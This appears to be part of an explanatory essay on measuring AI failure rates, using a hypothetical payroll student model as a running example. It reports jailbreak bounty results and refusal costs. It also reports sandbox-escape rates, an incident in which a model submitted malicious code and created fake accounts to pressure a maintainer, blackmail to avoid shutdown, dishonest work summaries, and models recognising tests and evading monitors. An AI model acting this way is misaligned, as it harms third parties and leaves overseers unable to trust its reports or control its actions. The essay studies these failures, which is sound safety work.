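| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the last system. Its one serious failure took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

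The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. If the last system were no better than the first, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes the queries are independent, but attackers build on what they have already tried. The counts also cover only people in the bounty programme. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacked the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

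Redwood's 0.003% is the share of ordinary outputs that were bad, while Anthropic's one in 198,000, or about 0.0005%, counts successful methods among the queries of people searching for one. The sixfold difference is therefore not a direct comparison of safety. An attacker who finds a method can reuse it, and most of that person's requests may then succeed until somebody blocks it.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is low for a chatbot but could still be a nuisance for a team of agents. If blocks fell at random on a payroll team's 1,000 calls, about 39% of its answers would involve at least one. (Some of the 0.05% may be real attacks, so the rate of false refusals is somewhat lower.)

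Outside testers also see progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, could bypass every system it tested, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Redwood had earlier doubled the time testers needed on a different task.

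Anthropic now sells one network in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. When Fable's filter blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. This resembles Redwood's second draw more than a refusal, and it makes a strict threshold less disruptive for users. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the filters. By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, but testing that claim requires determined attackers,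 whereas the drop in blocks is easy to measure on ordinary traffic.

The payroll company could copy this arrangement and pass any blocked request to the slow team that taught the student. Each false alarm would take six hours, but the fallback would be the company's safest system.

### When the model itself leaves the sandbox

Filters of this kind look for people misusing a model, but the payroll student model's likely failure is removing a safeguard while doing a legitimate task for an honest customer.

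Anthropic has a fairly similar test. The testers deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, so that the agent could reach credentials and files outside it. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5, released five months before Mythos 5.2, in 39%.

These rates apply only where an opening exists. The everyday rate is the failure rate multiplied by how often openings occur in real work, the same product as in Hubinger's penalty. If one call in 10,000 had an opening, a 3.1% failure rate would mean about 3,100 incidents in a billion calls, and a 39% rate would mean 39,000. Anthropic's test measures only the failure rate when an opening exists, and openings could be much more common for a customer with badly configured servers.

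A model has a separate failure rate for each kind of failure. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on a test of whether coding agents describe their own work honestly, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time and the older Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.2% of the time. Neither rate helps predict how often the model takes a credential it happens to find.

In July 2026, an AISI test of Mythos 5 accidentally reached beyond its sandbox. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the internet connected and the model's cybersecurity filters off. Nobody was harmed, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere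 from about 11% to 35%. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

### Models that suspect a test

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, according to a Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

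Suppose a model takes a share $a$ of test scenarios for tests and fails in a fraction $t$ of those. In the scenarios it takes for real, it fails in a fraction $r$. The testers measure

$$m=a\,t+(1-a)\,r$$

and want to know $r$. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, then $t=0$ and $r=m/(1-a)$. With a measured rate of 3.1%, $r$ would be 5.4% if the model saw through 43% of the scenarios, and 77.5% if it saw through 96%. Neither is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. The 96% comes from a different test from the 3.1%, and considering whether something is a test is not the same as deciding that it is. But the arithmetic shows how little a low score proves once a model recognises nearly every scenario.

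In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools went through each transcript and a judge scored the result. The judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model did in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

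The direction is unclear, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran versions of the July task in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise and gave invalid justifications for believing this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

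Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such failures as important evidence even when the model seemed to treat its situation as a simulation. This advice is also right for the payroll student, which learned on test copies and could easily mistake a customer's live system for another test copy.

Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the evaluation. The same doubt applies to the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Such a large change probably reflects some real improvement, but nobody can say how much without scenarios that the models treat as real.

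### Right once, wrong the next time

A test that asks each question only once can also mislead, even when the model hasn't detected that it is being tested. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only if a model was right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question, the average fell to 86%.

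If a model failed on the same 3% of questions every time, its score would have stayed at 97%. If it had a 3% chance of failing on each attempt at any question, all five attempts would succeed about 86% of the time. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, but the drop shows that many errors occur on some attempts and not others. A developer who ran the exam once and fixed every error it found would miss most of the questions the model answers unreliably.

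These failures are benign, and 73% of the wrong answers come from errors in visual perception, so the 86% isn't a safety rate. It matters for how developers test, because a student model that leaves the security monitoring on in one trial may turn it off in the next, or when the customer words the request slightly differently.

### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Developers can't test every situation, so they need the good behaviour a model learns in training to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studies this with fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

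Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* describes experiments on older models, one of which resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the choice, the rate fell to 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues trained the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, so it never practised the situation in the test. This training carried over better than training on imitations of the test. According to Anthropic, three million tokens of advice helped as much as 84 million tokens of imitations. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on imitations improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who had only the test score would not have known that the improvement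 didn't extend to the audits.

A model's earlier training can also affect what values it learns from alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. Similarly, two students distilled from the same teacher's answers might treat an unfamiliar situation differently if they started from different models.

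In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey gave a less optimistic account in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* reports methods whose effects spread to particular tests, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. A developer who has no evidence about a new situation is safer assuming that alignment training will generalize poorly to it.

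Distillation from a teacher's finished answers is closer to the training that left the blackmail rate at 15%, because the student sees what to do but not why. The payroll company could add the team's reasons for leaving safeguards alone to the training data, along with advice to customers about their own safeguards. Nobody has tried this on a student like that one, but it would take few resources and the results so far support it.

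AI agents can now do some of this repair work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Claude agents trained small open models to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. It also reports that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents had a score to improve for each failure, but no such score exists for a student's unknown failures. The blackmail experiments also show that a better score on one test may not carry over to another.

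### Failure rates in use

Developers publish far more about tests than about failures in ordinary use. One of the few measured rates comes from Anthropic, which monitored Mythos 5.1 and found unwanted behaviour, including cases with checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception in this monitoring.

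The same model could have a failure rate below 0.01% in use and 3% in a weakened sandbox. If every sandbox scenario offers an opening but only one real completion in 300 does, a 3% rate in the sandbox corresponds to about 0.01% in use. Even 0.01% isn't small for high-volume use. A billion calls would bring 100,000 incidents, and about one in ten of the payroll team's 1,000-call answers would contain at least one.

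Tests before release are too small to find failures this rare. One of Anthropic's main audits of Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's own report. Even if the sessions had been independent and none had shown a failure, the audit could have ruled out only failure rates above about 0.13%, and only on those scenarios. Forecasting from the riskiest test requests could extend such results, but only to similar requests.

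Monitoring real use removes the problem of unrepresentative inputs, but it counts only the incidents the monitor catches. If the monitor missed nine incidents in ten, a reported incident rate of 0.01% would mean a true rate of 0.1%. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A falling incident rate could therefore mean that models are behaving better or that monitors are missing more. To tell which, developers would have to insert staged incidents into the traffic and count how many the monitor catches.
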